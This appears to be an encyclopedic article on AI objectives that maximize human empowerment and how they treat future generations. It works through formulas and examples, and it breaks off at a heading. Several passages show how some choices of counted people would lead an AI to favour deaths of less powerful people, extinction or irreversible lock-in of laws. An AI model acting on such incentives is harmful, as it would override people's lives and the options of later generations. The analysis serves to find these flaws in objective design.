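# Future generations and the preservation of their options in AI objectives that maximize human empowerment

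## What a human-empowerment objective measures and where the future enters it

In artificial intelligence research, human empowerment is a person's capacity to achieve whatever goals they might turn out to have. Some researchers propose making it an AI system's objective, the quantity the system tries to increase when it chooses what to do. Such a system tries to leave people able to do many different things and lets them decide which to do, so it doesn't have to guess what they want. The more familiar approach is for the system to learn what people want and pursue it, but people's wants are hard to read and they change, and a capable system that misreads them will put great effort into the wrong goal.

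A human-empowerment objective needs a numerical measure of how much one person can do and a rule for combining these measures across people and times. An AI that plans decades ahead can change how much control people born later will have over their own world. Whether the AI takes this into account depends on easily overlooked details of both the measure and the rule.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

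The technical use of the word goes back to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire who wanted one general measure of how well placed a creature is. A bacterium does better near sugar, a chimpanzee with high rank, a person with money in the bank, and what these have in common, they argued, is more options. Counting the available actions would not capture this, since two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. So they borrowed an idea from the theory of communication. A channel connects a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that what arrives can carry about what the sender sent. Klyubin and colleagues treated a creature's actions as the signal sent and the state of its sensors some steps later as the signal received:

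$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\,S')$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions, $S'$ is the later state, and $I(A;S')$ is their mutual information, the average number of bits one learns about $A$ by observing $S'$. The maximum is taken across all probability distributions over action sequences. Many later authors use the state of the world instead of the sensor reading.

Suppose a person has eight buttons, each of which reliably opens a different door. If the person presses all eight equally often, seeing which door is open gives an observer $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information about which button was pressed. No other pattern of pressing conveys more, so the person's empowerment is 3 bits. If two of the buttons open the same door, only seven results can be distinguished and empowerment drops to about 2.8 bits. If the eight buttons open different doors but each works only half the time, and otherwise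 nothing happens, empowerment is 1.5 bits. If the doors open at random whatever the person does, it is zero.

The maximum in the formula can change the result greatly. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. The agent can reach either state at will, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If we instead assumed that the agent picks each action with equal probability, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits.

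### From a measure to an objective for assisting one person

Klyubin and colleagues had in mind creatures that raise their own empowerment. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot should also act to raise the empowerment of the human beside it. In one of their simulations, a laser bars the person's way, and the robot can block the beam without damage. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that follows the measure moves there without any instruction about lasers or the person's destination. The robot also needs no separate rule against injury or death, because a dead person's actions carry no information to any later state. These simulations compute empowerment only a few steps ahead.

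Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added the human's empowerment, multiplied by a coefficient, to a learning system's ordinary reward. They compared this approach with an assistant that tries to infer the person's goal. In a small grid world, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, and the assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. Over 100 trials, the goal-inferring assistant succeeded every time when it had a short list of candidate goals that included the right one. It succeeded in 50% of trials when every square was a candidate, and in 55% when the short list lacked the true goal, since it sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The empowering assistant succeeded in every trial but was slower, averaging 4.8 steps against 2.6 for goal inference with the correct short list. True channel capacity takes a lot of computation, so for a study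 in which real people steered a simulated lunar lander, Du and colleagues used a proxy that is easier to compute, the variance of the end states that sampled action sequences reach. According to Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Myers and colleagues (2024) instead approximated the capacity by training a network to find compact representations of states.

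The online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* extends the idea well beyond these modest settings. It argues that a safe AI at or above human level needs no detailed model of our values, because we will want the means to pursue whatever we value in the long run. It also notes that a person's empowerment falls towards zero as death approaches. This gives an assistant looking after one human a reason to keep that human alive, but it also means that an objective built on one person has no term for anyone who lives afterwards.

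### Individual power: how many goals a person can attain

Channel capacity takes no account of goals, which is a defect even with one person and a short horizon. Suppose an assistant can provide either the eight doors or a lamp with 1,024 settings that nobody cares about. The lamp gives 10 bits and the doors give 3, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment installs the lamp. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the shortfall from ignoring goals can be arbitrarily large.

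The most developed alternative comes from Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) builds the AI's objective in four layers, stating axioms at each layer and proving which formulas satisfy them. The paper contains few numbers. The small examples from here on are derived from its formulas, except those attributed to Heitzig and Potham.

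The AI, called the robot, has a model of the world: a set of possible states, the actions open to the robot and to each human in each state, and the probabilities of what follows. It also has a model of how a human would behave if they had a given goal, but no beliefs about which goals people actually have. A goal is a set of states in which the person would consider it attained.

The bottom layer is the capability $C$ of a human $h$ to attain a goal $g$ from a state $s$. It equals 1 if the goal already holds. It equals 0 if the world has reached a final state where the goal does not hold. In every other case

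$$C_h^{g}(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,C_h^{g}(s')\,]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the expectation is over what may happen if the human pursues $g$. Unrolled, this is the probability of attaining the goal, shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma_h$ for every step it takes. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, a goal that the person will reach in three steps with probability 0.8 has a capability of $0.8 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.58$. Heitzig and Potham justify the discount by saying that goals can become irrelevant over time. They are candid that the axioms leave many functional forms open at this layer and that they took the simplest.

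Individual power adds up the capabilities over all the goals a person might have:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for sure has 3 bits, the same as on the older measure (with the delay ignored). The exponent $\zeta$, which must exceed 1, expresses a preference for reliability. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, which puts four outcomes within reach at even odds, is worth $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$. Heitzig and Potham favour the value 2 because of a symmetry. A person who fully controls which of eight outcomes occurs scores $+3$ bits, and a person who watches chance pick one of the eight scores $-3$. (Strictly, they require that every state fulfil at least one possible goal, which keeps individual power from going below zero. They set the requirement aside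 when they compare their measure with channel capacity, and the examples here do the same.)

Extra options can lower the score because the capabilities depend on a model of how people really behave. Heitzig and Potham calculate how many options the robot should offer a person who picks the best one only with some probability. If $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person picks well, the best number is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. For $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$ this is about 19, so a twentieth option would lower the score, whereas a robot that maximized channel capacity would keep adding options.

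The axioms are also neutral between goals. Replacing a trivial goal with an important one does not change individual power if the person is equally able to attain either. The designer influences the measure by choosing which goals to list and how finely to divide them.

### From one person to many, and from one moment to the rest

Aggregate power combines the people present in the calculation at one moment:

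$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

It helps to read each term $2^{-\xi I}$ as a measure of how disempowered somebody is. With $\xi = 1$ the term is 1 for a person with no power, one half for a person with 1 bit, and one eighth for a person with 3. The sum collects these, and the minus sign turns the result back into a score in which higher is better. Two people with 3 bits and 1 bit have an aggregate power of 0.68. Two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 1, so the even split wins although the total is the same. (That 1 is below either person's own 2 bits, since every further person adds a term to the sum.)

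The parameter $\xi$ sets the strength of this inequality aversion. Heitzig and Potham prove that if $k \le 2^{\xi}-1$, nothing the robot can do for $k$ people who have 1 bit each makes up for taking another person's last bit. This protects a person's last bit against gains to one other person at $\xi = 1$, and against gains to three at $\xi = 2$. Gains to more people than that can outweigh the loss. At $\xi = 1$, for example, raising two others from 1 bit each to more than 2 bits each is enough. Heitzig and Potham concede that their inequality aversion may look extreme, and they defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

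Long-term power then takes in the future:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

For each possible course of events, the calculation turns aggregate power at each moment $u$ into a disempowerment term as before, multiplies that term by a weight that shrinks as $u$ gets further into the future, and adds up the results over all moments. It then averages these sums over all possible courses of events.

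The weight on later power comes from the robot's discount factor $\gamma_r$, a number below 1. At 0.99, the weight falls by half in 69 steps. The formula does not fix the length of a step, so this could be 69 years if the model moves in years or a little over a minute if it moves in seconds. Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom, which they call impatience, that later power should count for less. It says that if two paths differ only in the order of their first two values, the path with the higher value first is better. They do not derive this axiom from the chance that there will be no future.

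The parameter $\eta$ sets the objective's aversion to inequality in power over time. If two moments have nearly equal weight and the same aggregate power, then with $\eta = 1$ no gain at one moment can offset the loss of a full bit at the other, but a gain of about 0.8 bits can offset a loss of half a bit. With $\eta = 2$, no gain can offset even the half-bit loss. The axioms also permit other forms, including a plain discounted sum of $P$, which has no aversion to fluctuations. Heitzig and Potham chose the averse form because they want the robot to even out power across time.

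They made a similar choice about uncertainty through the parameter $\rho$. Consider a coin toss between a future that scores 3 bits and one that scores 1. The toss is worth as much as a certain 1.68 bits with $\rho = 1$ and a certain 1.46 bits with $\rho = 2$, while a neutral average would give 2. A practical advantage of $\rho = 1$ is that it is the only value that lets the robot compute a state's score directly from the scores of the states that may follow it.

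The robot chooses its actions at random with odds that favour higher scores, and a parameter $\beta_r$ sets how strongly. At $\beta_r = 1$ an action that scores 1 bit higher is twice as likely, and at $\beta_r = 5$ it is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid full maximization because they expect any measure of power to miss something, and full maximization would exploit those omissions the most.

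Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version already contained much of this under other names. They called individual power "ICCEA power", for informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous power. They fixed $\xi$ at 1, required $\eta$ to be above 1, and took a plain average over uncertain futures, which corresponds to $\rho = 1$ in the newer formula. They modelled people as expecting the worst that the robot had not ruled out. The 2026 paper takes the model of human behaviour as given and derives most of the formulas from axioms, whereas the 2025 formulas were largely chosen for convenience.

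Unlike the later paper, the 2025 paper also includes an experiment. In a small grid world with one human, a robot with $\eta = 1.1$ and both discount factors at 0.99 learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the human's way in all five training runs. This is a fair demonstration of individual power, but it does not test the sum over people or anything longer than one person's errand. The 2026 paper's formal results on the robot's behaviour also concern a single human each. So far, the formula is the only basis for predicting how long-term power behaves across generations.

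### Three places where time enters

Time first enters that formula through the person's own look-ahead. The factor $\gamma_h$, which is part of the capability $C$, determines how much a distant goal adds to a person's power today. A goal is a set of states of the world, so it can lie beyond the person's lifetime. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$ per year, somebody who could guarantee that a certain law will still be in force in 100 years would have a capability of 0.37 for that goal. That capability counts toward the power of the person who acts now. The ability of the people living under the law in 100 years to change it is a separate quantity, which counts toward their own power.

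That separate quantity could enter through the sum over future moments, which is weighted by $\gamma_r$. The formula recalculates aggregate power at each later moment and passes only the resulting number to the next layer, so the score does not depend on whether the same individuals have much power at different moments.

$P$ sums over a set of humans, $\mathcal{H}$, which Heitzig and Potham introduce when they describe the robot's situation. The set is fixed, with no index for time or the state of the world, so the sum for a moment two centuries away covers the same people as the sum for today. Whoever writes down the model decides whether the set includes anyone not yet born, and the choice of $\gamma_r$ does not affect this. A robot that barely discounts the future, but whose set contains only people alive today, would give great weight to distant moments in which none of those people are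 alive.

Heitzig and Potham discuss generations in an appendix, where they consider having the AI first compute each person's power over a whole lifetime, with weights that could follow life expectancy, and only then combine people. They prefer to combine people first, partly because aggregate power at a moment lets one reason about the balance between generations, and partly because economists who study growth and climate usually do the same. The same appendix sketches a rule against letting aggregate power decline. They address which people to count only in a remark in the conclusion, which says that in very large contexts, problems of population ethics are likely to arise, as they do in welfare theory, along with problems about who counts as human. In 2025 they had written only that such problems might arise. Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which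 different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

When an AI plans for a whole society over decades, the list of people whose power it counts can be too narrow or too broad. If the list includes only people alive today, the AI can increase long-term power through arrangements that serve those people well for their lifetimes but that nobody born later can undo, and the objective doesn't count the loss to those later people. If the list also includes people not yet born, they may come to outnumber the living. The AI could then reduce what living people are able to do for the sake of people who may never exist, or whose existence depends on what the AI does.

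## Three ways to decide which people are counted

Heitzig and Potham let the modeller choose the list of people who are counted, so one can compare different lists without changing any formula or parameter. The list might contain the people alive when the AI starts planning, or a fixed set of present and future people, or it might change with the state of the world, so that people join at birth and leave at death. Heitzig and Potham do not make the calculations below, which are derived from their published formulas.

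The arithmetic is easiest when $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all equal 1, as they do below unless stated otherwise. The logarithms between the layers then cancel, and long-term power reduces to

$$2^{-L(s_t)} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{u\ge t}\,\sum_{h}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-I_h(s_u)}$$

The right-hand side adds up the disempowerment terms of everyone on the list at every moment, and the AI tries to keep the total small. Whichever list the designer picks, people alive today contribute a term for as long as they live. The lists differ in how they treat everyone else.

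| List of counted people | Future person, before birth | Future person, once alive | Listed person, after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | nothing | nothing | up to 1 at every later moment |
| Fixed list of present and future people | a term based on what the person will be able to do | $2^{-I}$ | up to 1 at every later moment |
| List that changes with the state of the world | nothing | $2^{-I}$ | nothing |

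### People alive now

With the first list, someone born after the start never adds a term, even as an adult. The AI models such people as part of the surroundings, and their behaviour matters only so far as it helps or hinders the people on the list. In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about which populations are better than others, Greaves calls the corresponding moral view presentism and rejects it with an example. Two possible futures contain equally many people, none of them alive today, and their lives are blissful in one future and hellish in the other. If only present people matter, the two futures are equally good, which Greaves finds obviously absurd. An AI with this list would also be indifferent between a future whose people control their own lives and one whose people control nothing, provided today's people fared the same in both.

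People stay on the list after they die. A dead person can't do anything, so their capability for each goal is the discounted probability that the goal comes about anyway. At least one possible goal always holds, and if the world stays in a state that fulfils exactly one, a dead person has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits of power and adds a full 1 to the sum at every later moment. Once all 8 billion listed people have died, aggregate power is $-\log_2(8\times10^9) \approx -32.9$, and nothing that happens to their descendants changes it.

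It can still change in another way, because a capability is the probability that a goal is attained, whether or not the person brings it about. Suppose the world passes through 1,024 different goals on its own, one at each step. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and $\zeta = 2$, somebody who cannot act has capabilities of 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, whose squares add up to about 50. That gives 5.7 bits, more than the 5 bits of a living person who can freely choose among 32 goals. Channel capacity would be zero in this case. So an AI with this list has a reason to keep arranging the world after the last listed person has died, to fulfil as many of the dead people's possible goals as it can.

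### A fixed list of present and future people

Take a person whose birth is 100 steps away and who will then be able to attain any of 1,024 goals. Once alive, this person has 10 bits. Before that, the look-ahead in the capability formula already gives the person a score. Today each goal has a capability of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so with $\zeta = 2$

$$I = \log_2\left(1{,}024 \times 0.99^{200}\right) \approx 7.1 \text{ bits}$$

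Each step of waiting before a person's birth lowers the score by only 0.029 bits. For very distant births, the score levels off near zero because one goal is always already met. The AI can raise the score by securing the person's later options, or simply by bringing the birth forward.

The same options therefore enter the total twice, through the look-ahead at every moment before the birth and again at every moment of the life. Suppose the person lives for 80 steps with a constant 10 bits, and $\gamma_r = 0.99$. In units of 1/1,024, which is what somebody with 10 bits adds in one undiscounted step, the moments before birth add about 240 and the 80 steps of life add about 20. The moments before birth add more because the person's score is lower then, which makes the disempowerment greater, and because the robot's discounting gives earlier moments more weight. If the AI destroys half of this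 person's later options today, over nine tenths of the loss it records falls in years when the person does not exist.

Both numbers are much smaller than the effect of death. If the person has 0 bits from then on, the moments after death add about 16,800 units to the total. Doubling the number of goals open to the person throughout would reduce the total by about 130 units, counting both entries, whereas one extra step of life would reduce it by about 168. An AI with a fixed list therefore has a very strong reason to prolong lives, stronger than its reason to make them freer. Heitzig and Potham want the robot to protect people from harm, and a fixed list achieves that. But everybody dies eventually, so the total for any long future consists mostly of terms for the dead.

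With $\eta = 1$ these terms do little damage, because a constant amount added to every alternative doesn't change which is best. It does when $\eta$ is larger. With $\eta = 2$, raising the only person on the list from 0 bits to 1 lowers that moment's term from 1 to 0.25, a gain of 0.75. If the list also holds nine dead people with 0 bits each, the same improvement lowers the term from 100 to 90.25, a gain of 9.75. The AI would then work 13 times as hard for a living person at a moment when nine others happen to be dead. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, exclude this sort of influence by an axiom they call independence of the utilities of the dead. Their framework lets population size, birth dates and lengths of life vary, and the axiom leads them to a family of rules that add up each person's lifetime well-being above a fixed level. (Their framework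 also rules out discounting later well-being, which Heitzig and Potham's impatience axiom demands.)

A fixed list also treats somebody who is never born the same as somebody who has died, because neither can act. A designer can therefore draw up such a list only where the AI's choices do not affect who is born.

### A list that changes with the state of the world

It is tempting to cure these oddities by summing at each moment over the people who are then alive. The unborn and the dead drop out and nobody enters twice. If $N$ people are alive and each has $I$ bits, the formula for aggregate power becomes

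$$P = -\log_2\left(N\,2^{-\xi I}\right) = \xi I - \log_2 N$$

Doubling the population at constant individual power therefore lowers aggregate power by one bit. With $\xi = 1$, every person would have to gain one bit, which means twice as many attainable goals, to offset this. Eight billion people with 10 bits each have an aggregate power of about $-22.9$, far lower than the 0 of one person with no choices.

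Deaths now raise the score. If one person has 3 bits of power and another has 1, their aggregate power is 0.68. The score rises to 3 if the person with 1 bit dies, or to 1 if the person with 3 bits dies instead. If no one is left, the sum has no terms and the score is $-\log_2 0$, which is infinite.

The robot's soft choice among actions does not prevent this. Its odds of picking an action are proportional to the expected value of $2^{-L}$ in the next state, raised to the power $-\beta_r$. If an action is certain to leave nobody alive, that expected value is 0, so the odds are infinite for any positive $\beta_r$, even if the designer chose a small value to make the robot optimize gently. Heitzig and Potham's proposal avoids this because its list of people is fixed and the dead stay on it. But a programmer might easily introduce the problem, for example by looping over the people currently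 alive in a simulation.

Heitzig and Potham's earlier formula, from 2025, gives the same result. At each moment, the robot's reward is minus the summed disempowerment raised to the power $\eta$, with $\eta$ above 1. This reward is always negative while anybody is on the list. If the list could change, an empty world would earn zero, the best possible reward, and doubling the population would more than double the penalty.

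### The length of history

What holds for added people also holds for added moments. If aggregate power stays constant at $P$ and $\eta = \rho = 1$,

$$L = P - \log_2\sum_{u}\gamma_r^{\,u}$$

Every further moment adds disempowerment unless everybody in it is all-powerful, so longer histories score lower. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a history of two moments scores 1 bit below a history of one moment, and a history of 100 moments scores 6 bits below it. An endless history scores $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits below a single moment, because its weights add up to 100. Heitzig and Potham assume a finite model, so the endless case is a limit.

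This affects the fixed list too, through the way a model represents the death of everybody. The model can treat it as a final state, after which nothing more happens, or as a state that continues for ever. If the state continues, each listed person adds 1 at every later moment, and extinction scores worse than any future in which people have some power. If it is final, each person adds 1 only once. An endless future in which everybody has $I$ bits adds $100 \times 2^{-I}$ per person, which is less than 1 only if $I$ exceeds 6.6. The AI would then prefer extinction at the next step to an endless future in which everybody can choose freely among 64 goals (6 bits).

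### The axioms behind both results

Heitzig and Potham introduce the axioms responsible without discussing absent people. Under their axiom P4, called disempowerment focus, adding an "all powerful" human, one whose individual power goes to infinity, leaves aggregate power unchanged. Under T4, the same is true of adding a final moment at which everybody is all-powerful. The stated purpose is to give very powerful people little weight, which is reasonable when the list of people is fixed, since somebody who can do anything needs no help from the AI.

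P4 has a second consequence when the list can change. If adding an all-powerful person makes no difference to the score, then removing a person has the same effect on it as making that person all-powerful. Everybody with finite power therefore lowers the score, and by T4, every moment in which anybody has finite power lowers it too.

The proof of the aggregation formula shows that another choice was possible. Before the proof applies P4, each person's contribution has the form $-\alpha(2^{-\xi I} + \beta)$, where $\beta$ is a free constant. $\beta$ doesn't affect comparisons between alternatives with the same number of people. P4 sets it to zero. If it were $-2^{-\xi c}$ instead, for some number $c$, adding a person with more than $c$ bits would count as an improvement and adding one with fewer would count as a loss. Population ethicists call such a $c$ a critical level, and here it can be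 called a neutral level of power.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, show how close Heitzig and Potham's sum comes to having one. They prove that rules of the form

$$\sum_{h}\,[\,g(u_h) - g(\alpha)\,]$$

are the only ones that satisfy five conditions, where $u_h$ is a person's lifetime well-being, $g$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ is the critical level. Three of the conditions ask that names not matter, that more well-being for somebody be better, and that small changes have small effects. The fourth is that people who are equally well off in both alternatives, or who exist in neither, make no difference to the comparison. The fifth is that at least one population exists to which somebody could be added without making things better or worse. With a changing list, aggregate power meets the first four if one puts individual power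 in the place of well-being. It fails the fifth, because no finite amount of power is neutral.

### Averaging

The simplest repair is to divide the sum by the number of people:

$$P_{\text{avg}} = -\log_2\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h}\Big)$$

For equally powerful people this gives $\xi I$ however many there are, so the penalty for population growth disappears, but the incentive to remove people remains. Two people with 3 bits and 1 bit now score 1.68, and the death of the weaker person still raises the score to 3, so the AI gains whenever somebody with below-average power dies. An empty world has no average, so the designer has to choose a score for it.

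Averaging also gives strange results for births. If 100 people have 10 bits each, adding one person with no power lowers the average score to 6.5, whereas adding 100 people with 5 bits each lowers it to 6.0. The AI would therefore rather add the one powerless person than the hundred who can each choose among 32 goals. Greaves describes the counterpart for well-being, known as the sadistic conclusion, in which averaging sometimes ranks adding people whose lives are bad above adding people whose lives are good.

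Another drawback of averaging is that whether a new person improves the score depends on people whom the choice doesn't affect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that averaging behaves more and more like a rule with a fixed critical level as the unaffected population grows. For example, if half of a vast unaffected population has 10 bits of power and the other half has 1, the average term is almost exactly a quarter, and a newcomer improves the score only with more than about 2 bits. A designer who averages to avoid choosing a neutral level therefore still ends up with one, which the unaffected population determines.

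### A finite neutral level

Choosing the level openly means replacing aggregate power by

$$\sum_{h}\left(2^{-\xi c} - 2^{-\xi I_h}\right)$$

An empty world now scores zero instead of infinity, and people with more than $c$ bits raise the score. P4 no longer holds, since an all-powerful newcomer now adds $2^{-\xi c}$. The sum can also be negative, so the logarithm can no longer be used and the score is not measured in bits. The formula for long-term power would have to be rebuilt using the new quantity.

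A less obvious problem concerns the axiom that Heitzig and Potham call delay invariance (P5). It says that if everybody's capabilities shrink by the same factor, as they would if all goals became equally more distant, the ranking of situations stays the same. *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) studies the same kind of requirement for incomes, that multiplying everybody's income by one factor never changes a ranking, even between populations of different sizes. It proves that any such rule either counts every added person as a loss or sometimes counts adding a person whose life is not worth living as an improvement. The same argument applies to power. If adding somebody with 5 bits is an improvement, it remains one when a common delay takes a bit from everybody, and then another, until the newcomer has less power than any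 neutral level one might have chosen. Heitzig and Potham's sum counts every addition as a loss, while averaging sometimes counts adding a person with that little power as an improvement. A fixed neutral level avoids both results only if delay invariance is limited to comparisons between equal numbers of people.

Setting the level also requires a reference point. Well-being has a natural one, which Blackorby and colleagues define as a life exactly as good for the person as one with no experiences. Power has no similar reference point. A person with zero bits has no influence on what happens, but an infant or a very ill person may be in that position and still have a life well worth living.

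Whatever neutral level the designer picks, large numbers of people with little power can outweigh a smaller number with a lot. Greaves calls the general result the weak repugnant conclusion. A critical-level rule ranks any population, however well off, below some much larger one whose members are barely above the level. Under the power formula, unusually few extra people are needed because each person's contribution has a ceiling. At $\xi = 1$ nobody can add more than $2^{-c}$, and a person one bit above the neutral level already adds half of that. So 16 billion people one bit above the level outscore 8 billion people with any finite amount of power. If the larger population is only a tenth of a bit above the level, fifteen times as many people are enough.

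Raising the level makes that conclusion easier to accept but creates a problem for people below it. With a neutral level of 3 bits, somebody with 2 bits, who can choose among four goals, lowers the score by 1/8, and somebody with none lowers it by 7/8. Adding one powerless person is then better than adding eight people with 2 bits each. A middle value also has a drawback, which *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) points out for well-being. One person just above the critical level counts for more than a vast population living tolerably at exactly that level, because people at that level add nothing.

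Some philosophers replace the single level with a range. According to *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, adding a life whose welfare falls within the range makes the new population incommensurable with the old one, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. This may describe our moral uncertainty well, but an AI that chooses by comparing scores needs a further rule for cases inside the range. Greaves also reports a series of theorems, each proving that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition on a short list of plausible conditions, so a designer has to choose which conditions to give up.

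An objective must also specify which moments are counted. In *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (2024), a planner chooses the number of generations and extends the dynasty only if the next generation's well-being will exceed the critical level. A plain discounted sum of aggregate power would also have a neutral point for moments, at $P = 0$. Heitzig and Potham list this sum among the forms that their axioms permit, although a strict reading of T4 excludes it, because a final moment of unlimited power would raise the sum without limit. The neutral point is also oddly high. With $\xi = 1$ and 8 billion equally powerful people, aggregate power reaches zero only when each person has 32.9 bits, so every moment in which they have less would count against continuing.

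### Combining people first or lives first

So far the calculation has combined people at each moment and then combined the moments, which Heitzig and Potham call "momentism". Their appendix gives the formula for the other order, which starts from a lifetime power for each person,

$$L_h = -\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_{rh}^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta I_h(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

and then combines these values across people as $-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi L_h}$. The factor $\gamma_{rh}$ can differ from person to person. It suits somebody who is already alive. For somebody unborn it gives the greatest weight to the moments before birth, since the weights fall from today onwards.

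If $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ are all 1 and everybody has the same factor, both orders add up the same terms and give the same score. At other values, the scores can differ. Suppose two people live through two moments, and ignore discounting. In one arrangement, the first person always has 3 bits and the second always has 1. In another, they take turns. With $\xi = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, combining people first gives both arrangements the same score, because each moment contains one strong and one weak person. Combining lives first scores taking turns 0.44 bits higher. Now compare taking turns with an arrangement in which both people have 3 bits at the first moment and 1 bit at the second. With $\xi = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, combining lives first gives both arrangements the same score, and combining people first scores taking turns 0.44 bits higher. Combining lives first therefore guards against anyone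 being weak for a whole lifetime, while combining people first guards against periods in which everybody is weak at once.

Heitzig and Potham combine power across people before combining it over time, partly for the balance between generations and partly because growth and climate economists usually do so. They also have two practical reasons. Aggregate power can serve as a reward at each step, so standard reinforcement-learning methods can be used, and together with long-term power it could constrain an AI that otherwise assists a particular person. They note that welfare philosophers more often combine over each person's lifetime first.

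None of these reasons concerns births and deaths, where the philosophers' order has an important advantage. In their 2005 paper, Blackorby and colleagues insist that a rule with a positive critical level must use lifetime well-being. In their example, the critical level is 2 and two people have lifetime well-being of 4 and 1, so the total above the level is $2 - 1 = 1$. Ending the second person's life early, so that its lifetime value falls to 0, lowers the total to $2 - 2 = 0$. If the second person had never been born, the total would be higher, at 2. The rule can therefore count creating somebody as worse without counting killing them as better, because a person who dies stays in the population. If scores are instead taken moment by moment from a changing list of people, a person who dies leaves the list, and the rule no longer distinguishes killing somebody from never creating them.

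Changing the order is still not enough for power. In the example of Blackorby and colleagues, an early death lowers the person's lifetime score. But it raises lifetime power as defined above if the sum covers only the moments when the person is alive, because every moment adds disempowerment. Without discounting, somebody with a constant 10 bits who dies after 40 steps instead of 80 gains a full bit of lifetime power. A designer could prevent this by giving each person a fixed span from birth, say 100 steps, and scoring any part of it after death at 0 bits. Early death would then count as a loss, nobody would enter the sum before birth, and the dead would stop lowering the score when their span ended. A neutral level applied to lifetime power would determine whether a new person counts as an improvement. The designer would have to choose both the span and the level without help from the axioms.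 Unless the parameters equal 1, the designer would also lose the single score per moment on which Heitzig and Potham's learning method relies.

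## Leaving future people out: how lock-in follows

Suppose an AI must choose between two constitutions for a country. Under the first, every generation can amend the law. Under the second, machines enforce the law forever, and people alive today gain something from the certainty. The second is an example of lock-in, an arrangement of values, institutions or power that later people cannot change. An AI that counts only people alive today ignores what everyone born later would lose.

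In a simple version of this choice, one person is alive at a time, and a successor replaces them after 50 years, without end. Under the amendable constitution, everyone has 10 bits of individual power. Under the permanent one, the person alive now has 11 bits and every successor has 0. Unless credited to Heitzig and Potham, the numbers in this and later examples are derived from their formulas. This example uses yearly steps, $\gamma_r = 0.99$, and sets $\xi$, $\eta$, $\rho$ and $\beta_r$ to 1.

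| Whose power counts | Long-term power, amendable | Long-term power, permanent | Odds of choosing the permanent constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever is alive in each year | 3.4 bits | −5.9 bits | 1 to 620 |
| The living person, until death | 4.7 bits | 5.7 bits | 2 to 1 |
| The living person, who stays on the list with 0 bits after death | −5.9 bits | −5.9 bits | about even |

In the middle row, the designer ends the calculation when the last counted person dies. The permanent constitution then scores one bit higher, and at $\beta_r = 5$ the odds in its favour rise to 32 to 1. In the last row, the calculation still counts the dead, as in Heitzig and Potham's own formula. The terms for the years after death are the same under both constitutions, and they are so large that the living person's extra bit hardly affects the score.

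Near-indifference is dangerous when one of the options is irreversible. If the AI faces this choice once a year and is equally likely to pick either option, the chance that the law can still be amended after ten years is about 1 in 1,000. Updating the list every few years would not solve the problem, because the AI might make the constitution permanent before the next update adds new people.

### Control over the future as present power

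The AI has a stronger reason for lock-in when living people might want to bind their successors, because the ability to keep a law in force for 100 years counts as power today. If a person can choose any one of 1,024 laws and be certain that it will still hold in 100 years, these goals alone give the person 7.1 bits of power, with $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and $\zeta = 2$. If later people can repeal the law, and there is an even chance that they will, each capability halves and the total drops to 5.1 bits. Removing the successors' ability to repeal the law therefore adds 2 bits to the living person's power.

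This incentive is weaker for a constitution that millions of people choose together. One vote in a million hardly changes which law wins, so making the result permanent adds little to each voter's power. A ruler who could make the law permanent alone would gain a lot of power, but the other living people would lose some, and the objective gives their losses heavy weight because it is averse to inequality. The incentive is strongest where each living person can bind a separate part of the future, for instance through a family trust whose terms nobody may alter, or by determining the character of their own descendants. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also measure the power of groups by the goals they can attain together. That measure would fully count the present generation's joint ability to make the law permanent.

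### Caution that ends with the person

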